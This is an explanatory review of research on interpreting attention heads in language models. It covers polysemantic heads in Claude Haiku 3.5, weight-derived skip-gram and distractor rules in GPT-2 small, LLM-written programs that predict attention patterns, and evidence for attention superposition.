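In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku 3.5 predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting the breaks correctly. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, and an attention head in an early layer helps by measuring the number of characters between consecutive line breaks.

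When Luger and colleagues looked at the head's attention in ordinary text, they found three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Example | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Years | "1776", split into "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
| Split words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |
| Line breaks | Text of a fixed width | From one line break to an earlier one |

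They say that few of the examples they browsed fell outside these three groups, though they give no count.

A head can process different tokens in similar ways, in which case the three behaviours might really be one. To check, the researchers collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that gave the head's largest outputs. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors.

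Luger and colleagues use PCA only to suggest hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention score. The clusters in the keys are also less surprising than they look, because in an early layer the vectors for "1", a line break and the beginning of a word are likely to differ before the head processes them. The clusters in the outputs are more informative, because they indicate that later components could distinguish the behaviours. The researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but say that a more direct test would be to split it into three heads and check whether together they reproduce the original.

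Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They do not explain why it stops there. Earlier evidence had suggested that the head links the "1" in any year from 1000 to 1999 with the three digits after it. The tokenizer splits all these years in the same way, and QK attribution on individual examples paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits.

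The description "links the two parts of years from 1000 to 1999" is correct for 987 of the thousand years and wrong for 13. Someone who tested ten years chosen at random would miss the error about 88 per cent of the time. Collecting more top examples would not help, because the head attends only weakly in "1993", and a list of the strongest examples omits the cases where the description fails. A researcher who used QK attribution only on examples where the head attends would miss these cases too. Testing every year revealed the cutoff in one sentence, but it may be different in others.

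### The answer selection head

Kamath and colleagues had earlier studied how Haiku 3.5 answers multiple-choice questions. One question asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carried "B" to the answer matched a query-side feature, which represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question, with a key-side "correct answer" feature. To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and added them to the tokens of A or C. They report that the results supported the mechanism.

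The constant part of the query also interacted with the "correct answer" features, which would bias the heads towards correct answers even without a multiple-choice question. This was already a hint that the heads might do more than help answer such questions. Kamath and colleagues also warned that they had named the heads by their role in one prompt and expected them to have other roles elsewhere.

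Luger and colleagues looked at the top examples in ordinary text for one of these heads, which they call the answer selection head. None was a multiple-choice question, and they gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which the researchers say is typical of middle-layer heads. PCA did not help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed a continuous cloud without clusters.

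The attributions were more informative. The researchers describe three examples in detail: a multiple-choice question, a function for classifying sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, OV attribution indicated that the head copied content from the attended token. QK attribution matched a key-side feature for content the model had marked as relevant with a query-side feature for being about to produce that content. But the features differed between examples. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

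The head may therefore have one general function, or many separate functions that follow the same template. To investigate, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that the same weights mapped close to it. The nearest ones also marked relevant content, in a broader range of contexts. These features were almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the head's weights brought them close together. The same happened on the query side.

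If two features produce nearly the same key, any query that matches one will also match the other, so the head cannot treat them differently, even if the rest of the model does. This is the best evidence that the head has one function. In the same analysis of a year feature in the line-width head, the features with the strongest connections were all about years, as expected if that head's behaviours are separate.

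Luger and colleagues guess that the answer selection head has a single function, helping the model to repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, partly because they studied only a handful of examples. A bigger problem is that they have no description precise enough to test, since "attends to relevant content" rules out almost nothing. With a more precise description, they or another model could check every example for exceptions.

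The weights support one prediction that does not depend on a better description. If the head's relevance features are interchangeable, adding the sentiment key feature to a multiple-choice prompt should attract attention from the multiple-choice query feature. Testing this requires an intervention, because the two features are never active together in ordinary text. Kamath and colleagues made a similar intervention when they moved "correct answer" features from one option to another.

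### Which city does not belong?

The fourth head is also in the middle layers. The tokens it attends from and to most strongly are mostly place names, with some names of people and sports teams. In one basketball text, it attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. So the head does not simply link teams to their own players.

Luger and colleagues wrote sentences in which one item did not belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who had played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences stating that five cities were in the same country, when one of the five was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.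 The rate expected by chance is about 20 per cent.

These sentences alone do not show how the head picks out the foreign city. An earlier layer might already have marked it as surprising because the other four cities in the list are from another country. The researchers therefore measured queries and keys in separate short texts without a list. They took the head's query in "The country X" and its key in "The city X is well known", subtracted the average query over all countries and the average key over all cities, and computed the cosine similarities between the queries and keys.

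| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar. The head's query and key weights reverse this, so a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities and is nearly unrelated to those of other cities. The foreign city can therefore receive the most attention without a high score, because the matching cities score lower. Suppose each of the four matching cities scores −2 and the foreign city scores 0. If attention is split among only these five, the foreign city receives about 65 per cent and each of the others about 9 per cent.

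Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. The head could pick out the foreign city indirectly, by comparing the country with each city separately and lowering the score of every match. QK attribution between the country and the foreign city might then reveal little, because the negative terms for the other four cities would explain the result. The cosine similarities also leave out whatever makes the head attend to place names in general, since subtracting the averages removes anything that all the queries or all the keys share.

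Other heads also respond to mismatches. When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku 3.5 whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the colour was right for a banana, and another group did so if it was wrong, as with "red". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

*The Self Hating Attention Head* describes a simpler case in GPT-2 small. At "red", head 1.5 attends to "green" and "blue" but not to other copies of "red". If $x$ is the vector for a token, its match with itself is

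$$x^\top W x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i \cdot x)^2$$

where $W$ is the symmetric part of the QK circuit, and $\lambda_i$ and $p_i$ are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The squares cannot be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower the match, and 33 of the 64 are negative. Making them less negative increased the attention scores between identical tokens while leaving the groups of related words in place.

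For head 1.5, the two tokens are almost enough to predict the score. Replacing the position information or the output of the previous attention layer with its average hardly changed the head's behaviour. A table of token pairs would therefore give a fairly good description of where head 1.5 attends, but not of where the head in Haiku 3.5 attends.

### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

In one example from ordinary text, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". This made no sense as a relation between places, and anyone who saw only the two tokens would probably treat it as noise.

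Luger and colleagues ran QK attribution on the pair. The largest term matched a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" with a feature for Zambia at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned only one other country, Ivory Coast. If the head was responding to the difference between the two countries, changing the country at the query position should change its attention.

| Replacement for "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
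|---|---|
| None (original text) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Attention to the word "a" almost disappeared when the later place was Zambia or its capital, even though "a" and everything before it stayed the same. A description based on the word "a" alone can't explain this. The result is consistent with the head comparing the later place with information about Zambia stored at the position of "a".

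The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so the Zambia information in its key had to come from somewhere else. The only word related to Zambia earlier in the text was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation. Luger and colleagues ranked the model's heads by their attention from "a" to this name and found one in an earlier layer that attended to it. Its OV circuit wrote the same Zambia features that later appeared in the key at "a". The earlier head had moved the information from the name to "a", where the later head read it.

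The evidence is stronger for the query than for the key. The replacements changed the query, and attention changed as predicted. For the key, the researchers have the attribution and the earlier head's output, but they do not report removing the Zambia features from "a". Removing them while keeping "Ivory Coast" would be a more direct test. If same-set suppression were the only mechanism, the removal would not lower attention, because "Ivory Coast" does not match Zambia anyway. A fall in attention would support the attribution, in which the mismatch itself raises the score.

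This positive term is also hard to reconcile with the earlier measurements, in which a country's query had, on average, almost no relation to the keys of foreign cities. The results do not contradict each other, because an average near zero may hide positive and negative pairs. But suppression explains the low attention from "Zambia" better than the high attention from "Ivory". Most other African countries also attended to "a" much less than "Ivory" did, so a difference in country cannot be the whole explanation. Luger and colleagues say only that the head attends to "a" partly because of the Zambia feature.

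The direction of attention differs as well. In the sentences about cities, the head attended from the country to the out-of-place item. Here, it attended from the out-of-place country to a position with information about the main subject. Luger and colleagues think both are cases of a broader behaviour, attention between something that fits and something that does not, but do not have a complete description of it.

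### How far the examples went

Each additional step corrected a different weakness in reading examples. For the line-width head, the researchers could see all three behaviours in the examples, and PCA supported the division, but they found the limit at 1986 only by testing a systematic series of sentences. For the answer selection head, they could not form a hypothesis without attributions. For the fourth head, they needed constructed sentences to find the relation between countries and cities, then attributions and a search through earlier heads to explain an example that seemed meaningless.

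Reading examples is still the easiest step for other researchers to repeat. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages on Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. All the examples come from the Pile without its copyrighted parts, so they may not show how a head behaves on other text. Users of Anthropic's *headvis* code have to complete the parts that handle new sentences and attributions, and attributions also require a trained set of features. The public code does not include the search that led from "a" to "chikumbuso".

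Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand the fourth head, even with all these tools. When they returned to its ordinary examples with same-set suppression in mind, they found that some had nothing to do with places. Others contained attention between places in the same region, but no odd one out. They believe the suppression is real but explains only part of what the head does, even with places.

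## Rules and programs in place of example texts

QK attribution explains one attention score in one text, so a person still has to generalise from the results. Friedman and colleagues instead use the weights of GPT-2 small to compute rules that are meant to hold for every text. Each rule names a pair of tokens or features that should raise or lower one feature of a head's output. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) have a language model write a short computer program for each head. A computer can check these rules and programs without interpreting a phrase like "a comparison with a certain level".

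### Two scores behind every rule

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of every head. For the residual stream that the heads read, they used an existing SAE with 24,576 features. A rule links two of these input features, one at the query position and one at a key position, to one output feature of the head.

The value score measures how strongly input feature $k$ promotes the output feature when the head attends to a token where $k$ is active. The attention score of a pair measures how strongly feature $q$ at the query position draws attention to feature $k$ at the key position:

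$$V_k = d_k^\top W_V^\top u \qquad\qquad A_{qk} = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ and $d_q$ are the directions of the input features, and $u$ is the vector that the SAE uses to detect the output feature. QK attribution uses the same product for each pair of features. If $f_k(x_j)$ is the activation of feature $k$ at position $j$, the output feature's activation at position $i$ is, apart from constants and reconstruction errors,

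$$g_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \sum_k f_k(x_j)\, V_k\Big), \qquad a_{ij} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_q \sum_k f_q(x_i)\, f_k(x_j)\, A_{qk}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. Three kinds of rule follow from these formulas.

- **Skip-gram rule.** If $A_{qk}$ and $V_k$ are both high, the output feature should be active when $k$ occurs before $q$. This is a skip-trigram with an output feature in place of the next token, and its short form is "[k] ... [q]".
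- **Absence rule.** If another feature $k'$ has a high attention score with $q$ but a low or negative value score, its presence draws attention away from $k$, and the output feature becomes weaker. Friedman and colleagues call $k'$ a distractor.
- **Counting rule.** If several tokens compete, the total attention on each kind depends on how many of them there are, so the output feature may become active only when one kind is frequent enough.

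### "If ... then"

In the first layer, each input vector corresponds to a particular token, so a rule can name tokens directly. One output feature of head 0.0 is strongly active in "If that's his attitude, then" and "If you want to take the risk, then". Its highest-scoring pair has "If" as the key, with a value score of 0.139, and "then" as the query, with an attention score of 0.132. The rule is therefore "[If] ... [then]".

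Someone reading the examples would probably describe the feature as active in conditional sentences. The rule is closer to what a first-layer head can detect, because it also predicts activity at "then" in "If it rains, we stay in. He was younger then", where "then" is unrelated to "If". The examples also don't suggest every pair on the list. For example, "If" has an attention score of 0.088 with "you", so the feature may be somewhat active at "you" in "If you want".

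Some pairs are useless in practice. For the key "Both", two of the three best queries are labelled "pos69" and "pos81", apparently because they mark the 69th and 81st positions in a text. The researchers tested the rules on sequences of only 64 tokens, so these pairs could never occur in the tests. We can tell from the weights what the head would do if two features occurred together, but not whether they ever do.

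Another feature of head 0.0 is active in various texts about vehicles and needs a longer list of word pairs. Friedman and colleagues expect the feature to be active if any pair on the list matches. The highest-scoring pair is "vehicle" followed by "sober". None of the query words they print, including "sober", "cruise" and "seat", appears in the three top examples beside them, so the pairs responsible for those examples must be further down the list.

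### The web address feature and "twitter"

A third feature of head 0.0 is active at "com" near the end of a web address, as in "http://video.cnbc.com", but not in "http://twitter.com". The difference is due to the scores.

| Token at the query position | Earlier token | Value score | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "com" | "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "com" | "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

These scores apply to features with an activation of 1, and the model multiplies them by the real activations. Suppose all three features have an activation of 8 and ten other tokens have an attention score of 0. The score between "com" and "://" is then $8 \times 8 \times 0.079 \approx 5.06$, and "://" receives 94 per cent of the attention. If "twitter" is also present, its score is 6.21, so "twitter" receives 75 per cent of the attention and "://" receives 24 per cent.

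The input to the output feature falls from 0.90 to 0.18. Only 0.04 of this fall comes from the negative value score of "twitter", and the rest comes from the attention that "://" loses. So "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly because it matches "com" better than "://" does.

A collection of top examples would not reveal this rule. Addresses containing "twitter" barely activate the feature, so they never reach the top of the ranking, and the addresses that do look ordinary. If one web address in twenty contained "twitter", ten addresses chosen at random would all lack it 60 per cent of the time, so its absence from ten top examples would not stand out. A larger sample would make the absence more noticeable, but only to someone who thought to check for that word. Adding random inactive texts wouldn't help much, because a random position is very unlikely to be the "com" in a Twitter address.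 A researcher can find the rule from the weights by comparing the scores of every possible key with "com", including keys that no example contains.

However, the rule describes only one feature, and the head as a whole may behave differently. Friedman and colleagues compare this case to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one category among several features. Another feature may respond to Twitter addresses. If so, the head responds to all web addresses, and the exception comes from how the SAE divided the head's output.

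To test whether distractors have the predicted effect, Friedman and colleagues took texts that contained both halves of a skip-gram rule and added one to four copies of the distractor word at the beginning. They tested only first-layer features. On average, the output feature became weaker with each added copy. Any extra word takes some attention, so adding a neutral word the same number of times would show how much of the drop is specific to the distractor.

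### Counting "games"

One feature of head 0.10 tends to be more active when the word "games" occurs several times. Softmax can produce this behaviour without a separate counting mechanism. Suppose each "games" contributes 7.4 to the softmax total and all the other tokens, including an attention sink at the first token, contribute 60. One "games" then receives 11 per cent of the attention, two together receive 20 per cent, three 27 per cent and eight 50 per cent. If the output feature needs at least 25 per cent, it will become active only once "games" has occurred three times.

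A head can also compare two counts. If it attends equally to every bracket and writes +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, its output is zero when there are equally many of each. With three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the output is 0.5. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that a head can check brackets this way.

The top examples for "games" contain the relevant word, but a reader could easily describe them as "text about games". That description would wrongly predict activity in a passage about chess, football and cards that never uses the word. The evidence for counting is itself a set of texts with different activations. Friedman and colleagues isolate only a few such features and don't estimate how common counting rules are.

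### How common are absence rules?

The paper gives several figures for absence rules that seem to disagree.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over a fourth (abstract) | Features in the first layer with a distractor |
| Over a third (introduction) | Skip-gram features with a distractor, again in a remark about the first layer |
| The majority (results) | Skip-gram features with a distractor, with no restriction to one layer |
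| 5 to 25 per cent (results) | Texts containing a skip-gram pattern that also contain its distractor |

For the first three figures, the appendix defines a single measure, the percentage of output features in each layer that have at least one distractor. This percentage grows in later layers, so a majority of features can have distractors overall even though a smaller share do in the first layer. "Over a fourth" and "over a third" could describe the same first-layer result, since any share above a third is also above a fourth. They could also be shares of different groups, all features in one case and skip-gram features in the other, but the appendix doesn't define a separate group of skip-gram features.

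To find a distractor, Friedman and colleagues take the best pair for an output feature and look for any other input feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. This condition is easy to meet, because there are 24,576 candidates and a value score of −0.001 is enough. The distractor doesn't have to occur in real text alongside the other two features. The first three figures therefore count features that another feature could suppress. The fourth is more relevant to ordinary text, and Friedman and colleagues found that the texts containing a distractor had lower activations on average.

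### Testing the skip-gram rules

With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. To reduce this number, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and the 100 best queries for each key. They ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first multiplies the two scores, so it uses only the weights. The second measures how much the output feature's activation would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly, averaged over a small set of training texts.

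They tested 100 features for each of the 144 heads. For each feature, they used the 100 prefixes (texts cut off at the position under test) that activated it most strongly and 100 random prefixes that left it inactive. The appendix gives 150 of each, but splits them into three parts rather than the main text's two, so the final test uses 50 of each either way.

More rules gave a better approximation, and according to the abstract, about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Ranking by estimated effect found more of the active prefixes with fewer rules but produced more false alarms. Results were generally worse in later layers, even with more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input features may be poorly suited to describing what later heads respond to.

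These results cover only skip-gram rules, because the test counts a feature as active whenever any pair on its list matches. It would count the address feature as active in "http://twitter.com". Adding a pair can never lower recall, and a wrong pair lowers precision only if it matches one of the inactive prefixes, which seldom happens because they are random. The researchers acknowledge this in the appendix and suggest including texts with a range of activations. They also set precision to 1 when a list matches nothing, which favours very short lists.

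The search also assumes that the property that attracts attention is the one the head passes on, which is a problem for phrases in particular. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. The head finds the token by its position, but the output feature depends on the token's meaning. A skip-gram rule based on the value score would match an adjective anywhere earlier in the text.

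### A program for every head

Hayes and colleagues describe whole heads instead of features. Their programs take a text and predict a head's complete attention pattern, which has a weight for every pair of tokens. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP (2026)* also turns transformers into programs, but its models were trained on algorithmic tasks, while Hayes and colleagues work with four ordinary language models.

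The researchers recorded each head's attention on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and kept the strongest 2.5 per cent of the weights. They listed these as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a Python function that reproduced the pattern. The function could use standard language tools, for instance to parse a sentence's grammar. The researchers discarded functions that didn't run and scored the rest by Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. They then showed Claude the texts where the best function did well and those where it did badly, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version did better on new texts.

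The final library has 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models. It came from fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150.

An earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *ViewLLM* (August 2025), gives examples of such programs. One makes every token attend to the next token. Another spreads attention equally over all later punctuation marks. Both attend to later tokens, so they suit a model like BERT but not GPT-2. A third finds the grammatical relations in a sentence and makes related words attend to each other in both directions.

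The third program also shows how code can differ from its stated purpose. It numbers the words in the sentence and uses those numbers as token positions, shifted by one for the special token at the start. If the tokenizer splits a word into two tokens, every later word has the wrong position. This error is not apparent from the description "attends along grammatical relations", but running the program on a sentence with a rare word can reveal it.

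### How closely the programs match

To measure how well a program matches a head, Hayes and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU). For each pair of tokens, they take the smaller and the larger of the real weight $A_{ij}$ and the predicted weight $\hat A_{ij}$, then divide the total of the smaller ones by the total of the larger ones:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

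Because the weights from each position sum to one, an IoU of 0.69 means the program assigns about 82 per cent of the attention to the right positions.

Another program in the library often matched a head better than the one written for it, so the researchers also searched the library for each head's best match.

| Model | Heads | Mean IoU of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 |
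| TinyLlama 1.1B | 704 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 0.79 |

BERT, which also has 144 heads, was the hardest model to describe. For one BERT head, the program added attention from tokens to themselves that the real head didn't have. Many heads in every model remain poorly described, with an IoU below 0.40. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the scores rise with model size because heads in larger models have narrower roles. In their appendix, however, they describe the scores in the largest model, Llama 3.2 3B, as generally moderate and the matches in GPT-2 as closer.

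A high IoU is weak evidence that a program has captured a phrase-specific function. For example, a head might be at rest at 98 of 100 positions, giving the first token 0.95 of its attention. At the other two, "early" in "as early as" and "high" in "as high as", it gives 0.60 to the first "as" and 0.30 to the first token. One program always attends to the first token, while another does the same except in these two phrases, where it attends to the first "as".

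| Program | IoU over all 100 positions | IoU at the two phrase positions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first token | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| First token, except in the phrases | 0.89 | 0.43 |

Accounting for the phrases improves the score over the whole text by only 0.01. Reporting IoU separately for positions where a head is not at rest would make the difference visible.

The best programs for a substantial fraction of GPT-2 heads attend mainly to the first token. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of these heads occasionally do something else. This happens even less often in the simple stories, so a head that responds to computer code or legal phrases would appear to attend almost always to the first token.

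### Replacing heads with their programs

Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads' attention patterns in the models with the programs' predictions. They left each head's OV circuit unchanged, so the head still wrote its usual information from whichever tokens the program selected. They started with the heads that the programs matched best and measured the change in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error.

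Replacing up to 25 per cent of heads with programs raised perplexity by only 16 per cent, an increase of about 0.15 in the average loss. When a simple positional pattern was used instead, replacing only 5 per cent of heads raised perplexity in TinyLlama by more than 1,000 per cent. Replacing heads with a higher IoU raised perplexity much less, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model. These measurements used the same collection of stories as the programs.

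The researchers then tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Performance didn't fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30 to 40 per cent of the heads with programs. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture the function of up to that share of heads.

The conclusion is too strong for heads that are mostly at rest. The vector at the first token is usually small, so replacing such a head with a program that always attends there has nearly the same effect as removing it. If the questions rarely require the head's occasional behaviour, performance will stay the same even though the program misses that behaviour completely. Hayes and colleagues note that many high-scoring programs are simple, and that replacing a few heads sometimes improved performance, perhaps for the same reason that removing unnecessary heads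 can. The results are much better evidence for programs that predict varied attention patterns, since a wrong pattern would make the head move the wrong information.

### One phrase head described in three ways

The head that helps to predict "as" in "as early as" shows how words, rules and programs differ. Neo and colleagues published only a description in words, so the rule and program here are invented. The rule is "[as] ... [early, high, late, ...]", with a list of query words. The program predicts where the head attends:

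```python
def as_head(words, tags):
    n = len(words)
    attention = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
        if i > 0 and words[i-1] == "as" and tags[i] in ("ADJ", "ADV"):
            attention[i, i-1] = 1    # attend to the first "as"
        else:
            attention[i, 0] = 1      # rest on the first token
    return attention
```

The program has to accept adverbs because "early" in "could begin as early as" is an adverb modifying "begin". The summary "as ADJECTIVE as", taken literally, therefore doesn't fit its own leading example. A person overlooks the mistake, but a program that accepted only adjectives would fail on that example if the grammatical tags were correct.

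The table compares the rule and the program with GPT-4's description on four texts, each stopping just before the next "as". GPT-4's description lists times, ranges and comparisons.

| Text | GPT-4's description | Rule | Program | Real head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "could begin as early" | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| "whatever he wants so long" | Debatable | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
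| "even as a boy he could stay so long" | Debatable | Active, if "long" is listed | Inactive | Not tested |
| "the sky turned as purple" | Debatable | Active, if "purple" is listed | Active | Not tested |

GPT-4's description is unclear for the second text, the near miss that Neo and colleagues found, because "so long as" could refer to a length of time or to a condition. The rule and the program both correctly predict that the head is inactive, since there is no earlier "as". They make different predictions for the third text because the rule accepts an "as" anywhere before the current word, while the program checks only the word immediately before it.

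A rule for a later layer could avoid this problem by using an input feature that means "the previous token was 'as'". But someone would have to label that feature, usually in words and from its own top examples. Only first-layer rules are written in terms of exact tokens. Later-layer rules depend on feature labels, so they bring back some of the ambiguity that rules were meant to remove.

### Proving a description wrong

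To test a description in words, a researcher must first decide what it covers. Even for "years between 2000 and 2003", an example from Huang and colleagues, the researcher must decide whether to include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so the error rates they found for neurons in GPT-2 XL apply only to the clearer cases. For descriptions of spelling, they used a small program to decide which strings fitted, because a language model was unreliable at this.

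A rule is easier to refute than a description based on example texts. If "As" and "early" occur in the right order and the feature is inactive, the rule is wrong as stated, although an absence rule may explain the exception. A program is the easiest of the three to refute because it predicts a number for every pair of tokens. No simple program will predict every number correctly, so researchers have to decide how much error to accept. An average over all positions can hide the errors that matter most, as the example with 100 positions showed.

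Rules and programs also make it harder to describe a head using information it doesn't have. Neo and colleagues describe a GPT-2 Large head as active "when the phrase is 'Taken together'" at the start of a sentence. The head acts at "Taken", before "together" appears, so it should behave identically at the start of "Taken by surprise". A rule or program for that position could use only "Taken" and the words before it.

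The three forms also cover different parts of a head's behaviour. A program that predicts attention leaves out what the head writes. A rule includes an output feature, but Friedman and colleagues don't formally describe what that feature represents. A description in words can cover both the context and the predicted word, but doesn't have to.

### How long an accurate description becomes

GPT-4's description of the "as" head is a single phrase, but such descriptions scored barely better than guessing on average. For rules, about 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well on an easy test. A head's SAE has 2,048 features, so if every feature needed 100 pairs, a complete list would have about 200,000. Nobody could read a list that long, but a computer could search it for every rule that involves a chosen phrase.

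Programs are much shorter because each one describes a whole head, but many are also shorter because they leave out rare behaviour. A polysemantic head would need a separate branch for each function. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, would need three branches, and the branch for years would have to include the cutoff at 1986. Hayes and colleagues allowed only one round of revision and didn't report how accuracy changes as programs grow longer, so it is unclear how many branches a typical head would need.

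## Behaviours spread over several heads

Hayes and colleagues wrote one program for each head, and most other researchers also describe heads one at a time. But a single head may be the wrong unit to describe. It may be polysemantic, in which case it needs a separate description for each of its functions. Or one function may depend on several heads acting together, which researchers call attention superposition, and then a description of any one of those heads is incomplete or misleading.

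### Why a head differs from a neuron

An MLP neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, $w_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream. If a neuron is active both for years and for the second halves of split words, a large amount of $w_{\text{out}}$ in the stream could come from either, and later components need the output of other neurons to distinguish them. The information then depends on several neurons at once, which is called superposition.

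A head can write in more independent directions than a neuron can, and in GPT-2 small it has 64. It could write along one direction when it responds to a year and along another, at right angles to the first, when it responds to a split word. A later component that reads only the first direction would respond to years and ignore split words, with no help from other heads. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. They haven't determined whether the polysemanticity of their line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 involves superposition.

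Without superposition, a researcher could cover that head completely in three separate descriptions, but superposition means each description would also have to mention the other heads involved.

### How two heads can store three phrases

The current token only scales the vector that a head moves from "keep", so *keep in mind*, *keep at bay* and *keep up appearances* compete within one head. A model could use a separate head for each phrase, but *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out that this fails when the skip-trigrams sharing an earlier token outnumber the available heads. The model may then use superposition.

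In an invented example, two heads affect the next-token prediction when they attend to "keep". Head A adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "appearances", while head B adds 3 to "bay" and 2 to "appearances". Only head A attends to "keep" when the current token is "in", and only head B does when it is "at". Both do when it is "up", so together they add 4 to "appearances" and 3 each to "mind" and "bay".

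| Current token | "mind" | "bay" | "appearances" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | **3** | 0 | 2 |
| "at" | 0 | **3** | 2 |
| "up" | 3 | 3 | **4** |

The two heads together favour the right word in all three phrases. But at "up", A alone favours "mind" and B alone favours "bay", so someone who studied only one of them would not describe it as a head for "keep up appearances".

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reserve the term "superposition" for cases where a layer spreads computations over a smaller number of heads. Two heads that both copy repeated words would share a function without meeting this definition. Much of the evidence for attention superposition in real models does not distinguish it from this kind of sharing.

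### Anthropic's evidence from 2025

In their informal 2025 update, Jermyn and colleagues first tried to replace an attention layer with one that had many more heads. They trained the new layer to reproduce the original's output and penalised complicated heads. Some of the new heads performed a single skip-trigram or induction, but the results were messy, and the researchers could not solve the training problems.

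They had more success with multitoken transcoders. Each feature of a multitoken transcoder detects something at an earlier token and moves it to later positions. It does so with its own mixture of the model's real attention patterns:

$$P^{(f)} = \sum_h c_{f,h}\, A^{(h)}$$

Here $A^{(h)}$ is the attention pattern of head $h$, and $c_{f,h}$ is the weight, possibly negative, that feature $f$ gives to it. The researchers trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

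To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which every feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They call the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

Restricting each feature to one head would also cause problems if several heads did the same job. If two induction heads each move part of the information about a repeated word, an unrestricted feature can combine them, while the restricted version needs a separate feature for each. Another possible explanation for the unrelated tokens is that a feature tied to one polysemantic head has to accept all of that head's attention, including the part that serves other functions, whereas a mixture of heads can cancel some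 of it.

To look for functions spread over layers, the researchers also trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and one on each layer separately. The joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the other two combined. They consider this significant evidence that representations in attention cross layers. However, value vectors describe a token before any head has attended to it. If both layers encode that a token is "Paris", one shared feature can replace two, even if the heads in those layers use the information for unrelated purposes.

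They also asked whether attention behaviours come in natural sizes. A skip-trigram needs to move only one direction of information, while copying needs many, so they expected many small groups of related features and a few large ones. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, so there may be no obvious boundary between one behaviour and several.

### No confirmed example

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some functions are spread over several heads but have no confirmed example in a real language model. This seems to contradict the earlier update, which reported significant evidence of attention superposition. Luger, Jermyn and Joshua Batson co-wrote both.

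The 2025 comparisons show that a large set of features works better on average when each feature can use several heads, but they do not show how particular heads together produce a specific behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues also asked readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

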